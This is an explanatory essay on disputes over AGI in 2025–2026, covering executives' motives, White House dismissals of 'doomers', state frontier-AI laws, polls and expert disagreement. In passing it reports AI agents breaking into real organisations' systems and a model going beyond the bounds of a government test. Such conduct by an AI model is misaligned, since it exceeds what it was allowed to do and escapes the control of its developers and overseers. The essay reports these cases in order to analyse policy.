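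Mensch readily warns about dependence on American companies. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military* reports that he told a French commission of inquiry the army shouldn't let Anthropic's Mythos model scan its code, because France would find it almost impossible to stop relying on it. In *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), the June interview, he warned that Europe has two years to build its own AI infrastructure or risk becoming a "vassal state". This deadline is at least as convenient for Mistral as the AGI forecasts are for American companies. Although he doubts AGI, he clearly doesn't doubt the market for AI, since he expects Europe to spend more than $1 trillion on it in five years.

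LeCun's case is different because he held his opinion before he had a financial interest in it. *Europe's AI wake-up call* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he warned of a bubble as executive chairman of AMI Labs, his world-model company. He would gain if investors moved their money from LLMs to his method. But he was already dismissing text-only models in 2022, when he worked for Meta, which went on to spend heavily on LLMs. His opinion more likely led him to found AMI Labs than resulted from it. This gives more reason to trust his sincerity than Mensch's, but it doesn't make him right, and his 2022 prediction about objects on a table failed.

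Altman's and Amodei's motives are harder to infer. A slowdown would delay the models they want to sell, but it could also preserve their lead if companies like Mistral had to slow down too. Amodei has proposed that independent safety evaluators inspect Anthropic and its competitors, but a small company would probably find the inspections harder to afford. Hong notes that Altman used to argue that regulation would hold AI companies back. Altman may have changed his mind because OpenAI's agents had broken into real systems that summer, or because he wanted to influence rules that had begun to look likely.

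A company's sacrifices are better evidence of what it believes than its chief executive's statements. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model did not meet its safety standards. Advertising is an unlikely motive, because OpenAI gave up sales of a model that was nearly ready. Self-interest could still explain the decision, since a model that broke into customers' systems might have cost OpenAI more than the lost sales.

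Employees can also lose money by warning about AI. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", Jordan told Cerf that young people who resign like this know they will attract attention, and that they give up less money than they claim because they already have stock options. But options lose value if a warning scares investors or leads to strict regulation, so anyone who holds them has a financial reason to keep quiet.

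### What a motive can show

Knowing a speaker's interest helps when the only reason to believe a claim is that the speaker made it. How far such a claim should change a listener's mind depends on how much likelier the speaker would be to make it if it were true. Suppose that someone says AI is safe. In terms of probabilities,

$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{says so})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{says so})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{says so} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{says so} \mid \text{unsafe})}.$$

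A listener might start out 50% confident that AI is safe. A neutral expert might call AI safe 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. The expert's claim is then four times as likely if AI is safe, and hearing it should raise the listener's confidence to 80%. An executive who sells AI might call it safe 95% of the time if it is and 90% of the time if it isn't, so the same claim from the executive should raise the listener's confidence only to about 51%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sales pitch is such weak evidence.

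Many people mistakenly treat a self-interested denial as a sign that the danger is real. In the example, the executive's statement still raises the probability that AI is safe, though by very little. Huang's interest in selling chips is a reason to ignore his 0%, but not to expect a catastrophe. Similarly, Anthropic's interest in sounding powerful doesn't make its warnings false.

Unlike testimony, an argument is something other people can check. Landgrebe runs an AI software company, but people can judge whether non-ergodicity makes AGI impossible without knowing that. If Huang says that existing laws are enough, lawyers can check whether those laws cover an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers.

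Mind Matters (2026) makes a related complaint about people who call AI sceptics "denialists". The label prejudices readers against the sceptics before anyone has answered them, which logicians call poisoning the well. The complaint is correct, although the Discovery Institute, which publishes Mind Matters, promotes intelligent design and has its own reasons to want the human mind to be special.

Having an interest in a claim does not prove that someone is insincere about it. The best evidence would be a gap between what a company says in private and what it says in public. Baum's example is the oil company ExxonMobil, whose own scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicity campaigns cast doubt on it. An AI company would be doing the same if its researchers privately expected superintelligence while its lobbyists called it science fiction. Evidence that a company was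 insincere in warning about AI would be executives privately dismissing the dangers they describe to legislators.

Neither Baum nor Kayser-Bril produced a document of either kind. Musk's lawsuit made some internal papers public, but the 2019 contract and the memo about Microsoft's returns show what the companies hoped to earn, not whether they believed their own warnings.

A change of opinion that follows a change of interest would be weaker evidence that interests shape opinions, but there are possible examples. Baum counted Zuckerberg and Schmidt among the sceptics in 2018. Schmidt has since described AGI as the best hope for dealing with climate change, and Zuckerberg's company has spent heavily on AGI. Zuckerberg's case looks suspicious because he now has so much money at stake. But AI also improved enormously in those years, and many people with nothing to gain changed their minds too.

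To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to find people whose interests changed while the technology stayed much the same. One could start with researchers who left a university for an AI company, and compare what they said about AGI in the months before and after the move.

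## How governments have used doubt about AGI

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which improved on earlier models by less than many people had expected. That weekend David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising President Donald Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". (A doomer is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.) Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy, called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

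### What GPT-5 was supposed to have disproved

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints Sacks's post in full. He says the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a superintelligence. He saw the opposite happening, with the best models scoring similarly on benchmarks, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models specialising in areas like coding or mathematics.

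Sacks found this reassuring. Five American companies were competing to build the best models, so no single one would hold all the power. Open models, which anyone can download, offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. Models also did not set their own goals, and people had to prompt them, check the output and try again. He therefore thought predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". He was more afraid that companies and the state would join forces to censor people.

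A close race is evidence against one company pulling far ahead, which some people had feared. But it doesn't show how far any company is from AGI. Suppose five companies each double the ability of their models every six months, and the last is three months behind the first. The leader's model is only about 1.4 times as capable as the last company's, but after five years all five companies' models are about 1,000 times as capable as when they started. Several companies could reach AGI within months of each other.

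Believers in a rapid take-off also predict that progress will speed up once AI does much of AI research. In August 2025 AI did little of that research, so they had no reason to expect a take-off yet.

Krishnan's claim was stronger than Sacks's, and GPT-5 didn't support it. OpenAI had designed the model to be cheap and fast, and a more capable reasoning model that it had not released had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A modest release is some evidence that AGI is further off, but not much. Imagine someone who gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and who thought a release like GPT-5 had a 60% chance of happening if AGI was that close and an 80% chance if it wasn't. After the release, the probability should be

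$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.60}{0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.70 \times 0.80} \approx 0.24.$$

That is a fall of six percentage points. The release would disprove the claim that AGI is imminent only if such a release were very unlikely with AGI near.

Krishnan's claim is easy to defend if "imminent" means within six months. But Marcus, who also treated GPT-5 as a failure, put AGI about eight to fifteen years away. That is soon for a government that may need several years to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it.

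Sacks was more careful than Krishnan, writing that the AI race was "highly dynamic so this could change". In September 2026 he told Bloomberg that the industry had become a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a summary of the interview by the Chinese news site ifeng, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). If he was right, one of his main reasons for calm no longer held, because he had relied on five strong competitors to keep each other in check.

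### The "AI 2027" forecast

The take-off scenario that officials had heard most often was *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three others. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers early in 2027 and then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows around the end of the year.

The group never firmly predicted AGI in the year in the title. When they began writing, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but by publication his median was 2028, meaning he thought AGI was as likely to come before then as after. Lifland expected it later. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. At the end of December the group published a new version of their forecasting model. Its date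 for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old version's, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In spring 2026, after AI had improved at coding faster than they expected, they moved their dates earlier again.

Krishnan responded to the November revision by saying that if the "AI 2027" scenario had become AI 2030 within six months, it needed new branding. That is fair criticism of the title, which gave many readers the impression of a firm date. It is also fair to judge forecasters by how often they revise. But after moving their date from 2028 to 2030, the forecasters still thought AGI would probably come soon, so the revision isn't evidence that they were wrong to expect AGI at all. If moving the date later refuted the forecast, then moving it earlier in spring 2026 should have restored it, but nobody in the administration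 seems to have drawn that conclusion.

### "Panic", "hoax" and "Trojan horse"

By September 2026 the administration was talking less about dates and more about the people giving the warnings. Sacks had begun to do this in November 2025, when he blamed public hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He left his White House job in March 2026 but remained co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers.

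Coxon then resigned from Anthropic, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sacks told an interviewer "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, though Hallas (2026), summarising the charge in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, gives only that word. He complained too of a "fear-mongering playbook", which Rozen (2026), in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*, took to mean advocacy campaigns and media coverage.

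None of this amounts to saying that AGI is impossible. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sacks telling the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "to agree not to build it". That advice makes sense only if they might otherwise succeed. He also grants that some present dangers are serious. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he describes Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon", but says there is "very little evidence" for an imminent catastrophe that would require the government to intervene.

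Trump's position changed within a day. On Sunday 13 September he told reporters that he wouldn't downplay concerns about AI, according to ABC7 New York's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). On Monday he posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail it needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also said that day, in a telephone call to Huang, who was on stage at a conference, that "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world".

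Trump did not mention AGI in any of these remarks. He denied that AI would take over, and he said that the campaign to slow it down served his political opponents or China. He clearly thinks AI is powerful. He told Huang that it was "bigger than the internet", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), and told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". A technology powerful enough to decide which country comes out on top could presumably also do great harm. Trump seems to think the right president will prevent such harm, but that safeguard would end when he left office.

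| Speaker | When | Words | What the speaker denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan | August 2025 | Imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" | That AGI is near |
| Sacks | August 2025 | "The Doomer narratives were wrong" | That one model was racing ahead to superintelligence |
| Sacks | September 2026 | "I think this is becoming a panic" | That the danger justifies the alarm, and that the alarm is spontaneous |
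| Trump | September 2026 | A takeover by AI "is a HOAX" | That AI will take over, and that the warnings are honest |
| Vance | September 2026 | "There are obviously risks to AI" | Nothing about AGI or its dangers, though he distrusted the companies' motives |

In the last row, Vice President JD Vance says that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He presumably meant that the rules would secretly benefit the companies. Trump made the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The same rules can't both enrich a company and ruin it. If Trump is right about the cost, the executives are arguing against their own interests, which is a reason to take them more seriously.

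### What the same government did

The administration had already treated at least one model as dangerous. When Anthropic's Mythos showed how well AI could find and exploit flaws in software, the White House considered reviewing new models before their release. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that officials had planned a 90-day review, but that Trump weakened it after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in frontier AI. Their warning is hard to reconcile with their claim that AI isn't improving dangerously fast.

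The executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. It expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that, in effect, companies now need a licence. It reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could restore them only on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

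The government that called the warnings a hoax had taken a company's best products off the market for almost three weeks. In September, Trump boasted in a post that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. These positions don't quite contradict each other, since someone can fear that hackers will misuse a model and still think that it will never take over the world. But doubts about AGI did not keep the administration from intervening.

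The doubts were probably not the original reason for the Trump administration's opposition to regulation either. Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025, more than six months before GPT-5 came out. Basu describes Sacks's agenda as moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China as the main threat. GPT-5 gave supporters of this agenda another argument for what they were already doing. Evidence that doubt about AGI made a difference would be a decision that officials changed because of it. The clearest change on record, from 90 days to 30, followed a warning about speed and China.

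Most of the rules the administration opposed would have bound it as well as the companies. Under a statute, a developer knows in advance what it has to do, and a court can decide whether the government has gone too far. Export controls and requests leave much more to officials' discretion. In November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about the June framework, according to The Information. Trump may not think this matters. He told reporters in September that the United States already has the means to regulate and prosecute AI companies (KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*), but outsiders cannot check how well those means work.

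Sacks prefers product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. He told the companies to stop asking for an approval process that would replace liability, and to stop seeking an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". According to ifeng, he was open to standards for transparency and auditing if the auditors were truly independent, but two days later Rozen reported him saying that no new regulation was needed.

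A court can hold a developer liable without deciding whether its system is an AGI. It asks what harm the system did and whether it was defective. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026, European law will also treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove negligence. But lawsuits come after the harm, and if an AI caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as Amodei fears, most developers would go bankrupt long before they had compensated everyone. Liability therefore works much better for ordinary accidents than for the disasters that Sacks and Amodei disagree about.

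### Von der Leyen's forecast

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, exaggerated the evidence for human-level AI instead of dismissing it. She told a conference on the EU budget in May 2025 that when the current budget was negotiated, people had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year", she said. She was arguing that the EU needed a more flexible budget because the world changes too fast for a seven-year plan.

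That November, dozens of scientists published an open letter asking her to withdraw the statement. When asked for the evidence behind it, the Commission had cited public statements by Amodei, Altman and Huang, among other things. The signatories called the three men's statements marketing and said a public body should not repeat companies' claims as though they were science.

They were right that a chief executive's forecast is no substitute for an independent assessment. The Commission could have asked researchers on both sides, and von der Leyen could have said how uncertain the date was.

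But her forecast has held up better than the signatories would have expected. It was for 2026, the year in which AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and other conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. AI did more than approach human reasoning in mathematics, though METR's tests suggest that it still falls some way short of the judgement people use in their jobs. "Human reasoning" could mean either, so both she and her critics could claim to be right. The phrase was too vague to be a good basis for public spending, even if the forecast had come entirely from academics.

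### Has belief in AGI produced bad law?

Milton Mueller studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In his *Journal of Cyber Policy* article *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, he argues that belief in AGI has led to bad law. He objects to its assumptions that a machine could have general and unlimited intelligence, that it could have aims of its own, and that greater intelligence would by itself give it power over the physical world. He thinks a machine that escapes everyone's control is a fantasy, because machines depend on people for electricity, chips and instructions. He argues that legislators who believe in AGI try to regulate "AI" as a single thing, when they should deal with particular uses through the law that already covers them. For example, copyright law can deal with the copying of training data, and medical regulators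 can deal with AI in medicine.

The third assumption is the easiest to attack, because a clever program can't do much without access to anything. But companies give their models access, and the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so while relying on people for electricity.

The laws that American states have passed offer a way to test the claim about law. If belief in AGI had distorted these laws, the duties they impose would probably depend on whether a system is an AGI or close to becoming one.

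| Law | Whom the main duties fall on | What they require | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above a computing threshold, with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
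| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe most of these duties, and none of them depends on AGI. California's computing threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

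$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* the number of tokens it trains on. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens, however good or bad it turned out to be. A true AGI that someone managed to train with a tenth of the computing would fall outside the law. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed used the same number, together with a minimum cost for the computing.

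California's law applies only to "foundation models", which learn from broad data and can do a wide range of tasks. This requires some generality, but much less than AGI would. Language models met the requirement years before anyone at OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived.

The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model that gives expert help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Only the last, evading control, sounds like the fear that Mueller calls an illusion, and Claude Mythos 5 did something similar on a small scale when it went beyond a British government test.

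Mueller could say that these laws would never have passed without fear of AGI. That may be true, since many of the people who campaigned for them worry about superintelligence, and the fear may have won votes in the legislatures. But a law can be good even if people supported it for a bad reason. If every legislator became convinced that AGI was impossible, large developers would still have to report dangerous incidents, and there would still be a good reason to require it.

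His preference for regulating particular uses suits some problems better than others. A medical regulator can examine an AI that reads X-rays, but no regulator is in charge of every system that a general-purpose model might break into. The state laws have a different weakness because they rely on computing power and revenue, which are rough guides to danger. A small company with a very capable model would escape the heaviest duties, even though its model could do as much damage as a large company's. Legislators chose these measures because they are easy to check. Nobody has found a measure of danger that is as easy to check, and it would certainly be harder to check whether a model is an AGI.

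### The midterm campaign

Basu reports that Sacks also endorsed an operation worth more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda in the midterm elections and punish candidates who wanted tougher regulation. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, called for action to slow AI development. According to Basu, people at the AI companies feared that warning about catastrophe would come to look like opposing Trump, and that voters would then judge the warnings along party lines.

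The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but AGI had little to do with it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) lists the AI issues that candidates of both parties campaigned on: lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and finds that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while those that favoured safety rules did well. Transformer thinks these results make strong federal legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

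## What experts and the public believe

AGI hardly came up in the midterm campaign, but most Americans worried that autumn about what AI might do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own and harming people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

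Both polls came out after Brockman and Huang had said that AGI was here. Their main results concern danger and control, not whether people believed the two men. But pollsters had asked some of the same questions before September, which gives a rough idea of how much opinion changed. YouGov (2026), in a poll for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June, found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said much the same in an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October. Quinnipiac's figures on whether AI does more harm than good had also changed little since March.

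Alarm also appears to be growing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slowdown and Trump's "hoax" post all came within two weeks of the arrival claims, so no poll could separate their effects.

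Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, takes a Politico poll to mean that the public believes AI leaders' warnings. But trust in those leaders can't be the main reason for that belief. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in them and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have been both distrustful and concerned.

How much worry polls find also depends on which answers people can choose from. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup (2026) found that only 39% thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. But Gallup's respondents could also say that it does equal amounts of both, and 52% did.

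### Smarter than whom?

YouGov came closer to asking about AGI in July 2026, when it asked 1,110 American adult citizens whether AI can think better or worse than various people. Compared with the average person, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. So 58% thought AI at least matched the average person, which is roughly where *From AGI to ASI* puts the bar for AGI. The answers changed a great deal with the comparison, as YouGov's figures show:

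| AI compared with | "Better" minus "worse", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The average toddler | +45 |
| The average high school student | +27 |
| The average person | +4 |
| The average college professor | +1 |
| The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson | −4 |
| People, at questions of fact | +26 |
| People, at complex reasoning | +5 |
| People, at creativity | −12 |

Some respondents were marking down the other party rather than estimating ability. AI came out 13 points ahead of Democrats and 15 points ahead of Republicans, but only 4 points ahead of the average person.

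Pollsters would find it hard to get better answers by using the term "AGI" itself. In April 2026 only 34% of Americans could tell YouGov what "LLM" stands for, and there is no reason to think they know "AGI" much better. Even "AI" means different things to different people. When Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, chatbots most often came to mind first, but about one person in ten thought of robots and science fiction.

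The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" in an American survey and asked separately about "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI. A majority thought either that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI or that developers should first confirm it was safe and controllable. Just under one in ten wanted companies to develop it as normal or as fast as possible. Respondents were even more reluctant about superhuman AI. A campaign group's poll deserves some caution, but Quinnipiac, which does not campaign on AI, found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

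### What experts expect

Experts know the terms, but the wording affects their answers too. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every job, and the 69-year difference can't come from what the researchers knew about AI.

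More recent forecasters expected human-level machines much sooner. Epoch AI, a research group, describes entrants in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, half of whom expected such machines by 2030. Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years. Epoch AI defines the milestone as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, apparently including physical work. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* seems to describe the same forecasters and reports the same date, but it defines the milestone as beating people at every *cognitive* task, which leaves out physical work.

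An older canvassing by Imagining the Digital Future asked instead whether scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had arrived. In that canvassing, 45% thought this likely and 49% thought it unlikely. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI is already here, could reasonably have answered "unlikely" because he knows how many colleagues disagree with him.

None of these questions measures how many experts think AGI is *impossible*. The AAAI survey didn't either, since it asked about scaling up the methods of the time. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* is also about speed, and contrasts the average expert with Amodei, who said in early 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. An expert could disagree with him because they expect AGI ten years later.

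Researchers also disagree about what happens once AI can improve itself. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which drew on people at leading companies and academics who had published on the subject, found no agreement on whether this would lead to an explosive increase in ability, or when. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% of the public favoured slowing or stopping it.

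### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Kayser-Bril and O'Sullivan complain, as others had before them, that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* criticises the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both.

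*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides one version of the charge into two steps. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, which in turn supposedly distract people from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and investors' enthusiasm doesn't by itself stop anyone from dealing with biased software. The paper acknowledges that executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves instead.

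Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested whether the warnings distract ordinary readers. Their three online survey experiments, published in *PNAS* in 2025, had 10,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how concerned participants were about different kinds of harm.

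Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not change their concern about immediate harms such as bias. This counts against the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts people from those harms. In all the experiments, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence about readers, but a survey respondent can worry about two things at once, while a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential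 plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. The effect of reading a few headlines may also differ from the effect of hearing about extinction for years.

Researchers could test whether warnings about extinction draw institutions' attention away from other harms by counting how much time legislators and reporters gave to each kind of harm before and after a burst of warnings. The autumn of 2026 would be a good case. The news was full of talk about extinction, but midterm candidates still campaigned on more immediate problems. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. The warnings clearly didn't drive out the other subjects, though nobody knows how much attention those subjects would have received without the warnings.

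### Why experts disagree

People may disagree about existential risk because they disagree about whether a machine can be built, what it would do, or how much the outcome matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to separate these disagreements by analysing Lex Fridman's podcast from its first episode in April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently broke down what each guest said about AI risk into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the two analyses with the source and merged them. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

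Koçak and colleagues compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. They found 7,526 pairs in which the speakers contradicted each other, and traced each contradiction to its "root" disagreements, those that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled something else first.

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
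| Causal | Well-behaved AI systems can contain a dangerous one | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | New technologies have always led to countermeasures | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | Permanent control of AI amounts to a perpetual safety machine | about 5.5% | about 4.1% |

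About two-thirds of the root disagreements concern causes and forecasts, and only about a ninth concern values. The examples come mostly from LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects gradual progress and thinks countermeasures will keep up, while Yampolskiy answers that there is no second chance after an extinction. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, and Landgrebe and Smith make the same comparison for AGI itself.

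The table has no row for feasibility, because a belief about whether AGI can be built could be a forecast, a causal claim or a definition. The most relevant figure is that ten optimistic arguments, from ten speakers, relied on there being no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. These made up roughly one in nine of the optimistic arguments, and their claim is much weaker than saying superintelligence can never be built. Another six held that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, whereas animals evolved. Doubts about feasibility are only one of several reasons for optimism, at least among Fridman's guests.

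Fridman's guests are mostly people who like to talk about technology, so they may share more values with each other than members of the public do. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Still, a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that they differed mainly over forecasts and causes. Those experts hardly moved towards agreement, even though the project identified where they disagreed.

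Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two broad outlooks: some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that they can't. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

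Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts. That may help, but the survey doesn't show that learning the concepts makes anyone worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about them than people who think the subject is nonsense. LeCun, for example, knows the argument that an AI would try to stay switched on, and rejects it. Field's survey also defines AGI as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. That is a far higher bar than most definitions set, so an expert could think AGI in this sense is remote and still expect a machine that does most office work soon.

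### Do denials change minds?

Hoes and Gilardi used headlines about AI's dangers and benefits, so their experiments don't show how reading that AGI is impossible affects people's worries. To test this directly, researchers could give one group an argument like Landgrebe and Smith's, a second group the same argument with a reply, and a third group neither, then compare the groups' worries. They should also ask about hacking and job losses, because readers might wrongly conclude that these are impossible too.

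A related worry is false balance, in which journalists give two sides equal space although the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. False balance is harder to identify in reporting on AGI than in reporting on climate change, because experts are divided about when AGI will come and how dangerous it would be. An article could fairly quote one expert who expects AGI within ten years and one who doesn't, but if it did the same for whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risk, it would misrepresent Field's sample, in which 78% thought they should.

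Political denials, unlike scientific ones, may make an opinion a mark of loyalty. In the poll that YouGov took before September, Republicans and Democrats differed by 5 points on whether AI was advancing too quickly. In its poll after Trump's "hoax" post, they differed by 24 points on whether the risks were very serious. The questions were different, so the gap may not have grown, and Ortutay and Sanders still found concern about AI's speed in both parties in October. But Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes over forecasts could become disputes over identity, and new evidence would then persuade fewer people.

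Marcus worries about the opposite mistake, that people who keep announcing imminent AGI may create a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" in which nobody listens when it does arrive. He offers no data for this, and his main complaint in the same essay is that governments believed the announcements too readily. Both could be true, since people may believe the announcements at first and grow tired of them later.

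White House officials used GPT-5's disappointing release and the revision of "AI 2027" to dismiss the forecasters. The public seems to have reacted differently. The share of people who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026, even though several predictions failed during that time. The question covers every kind of harm, so the result is only weak evidence about whether people still trust warnings about AGI.

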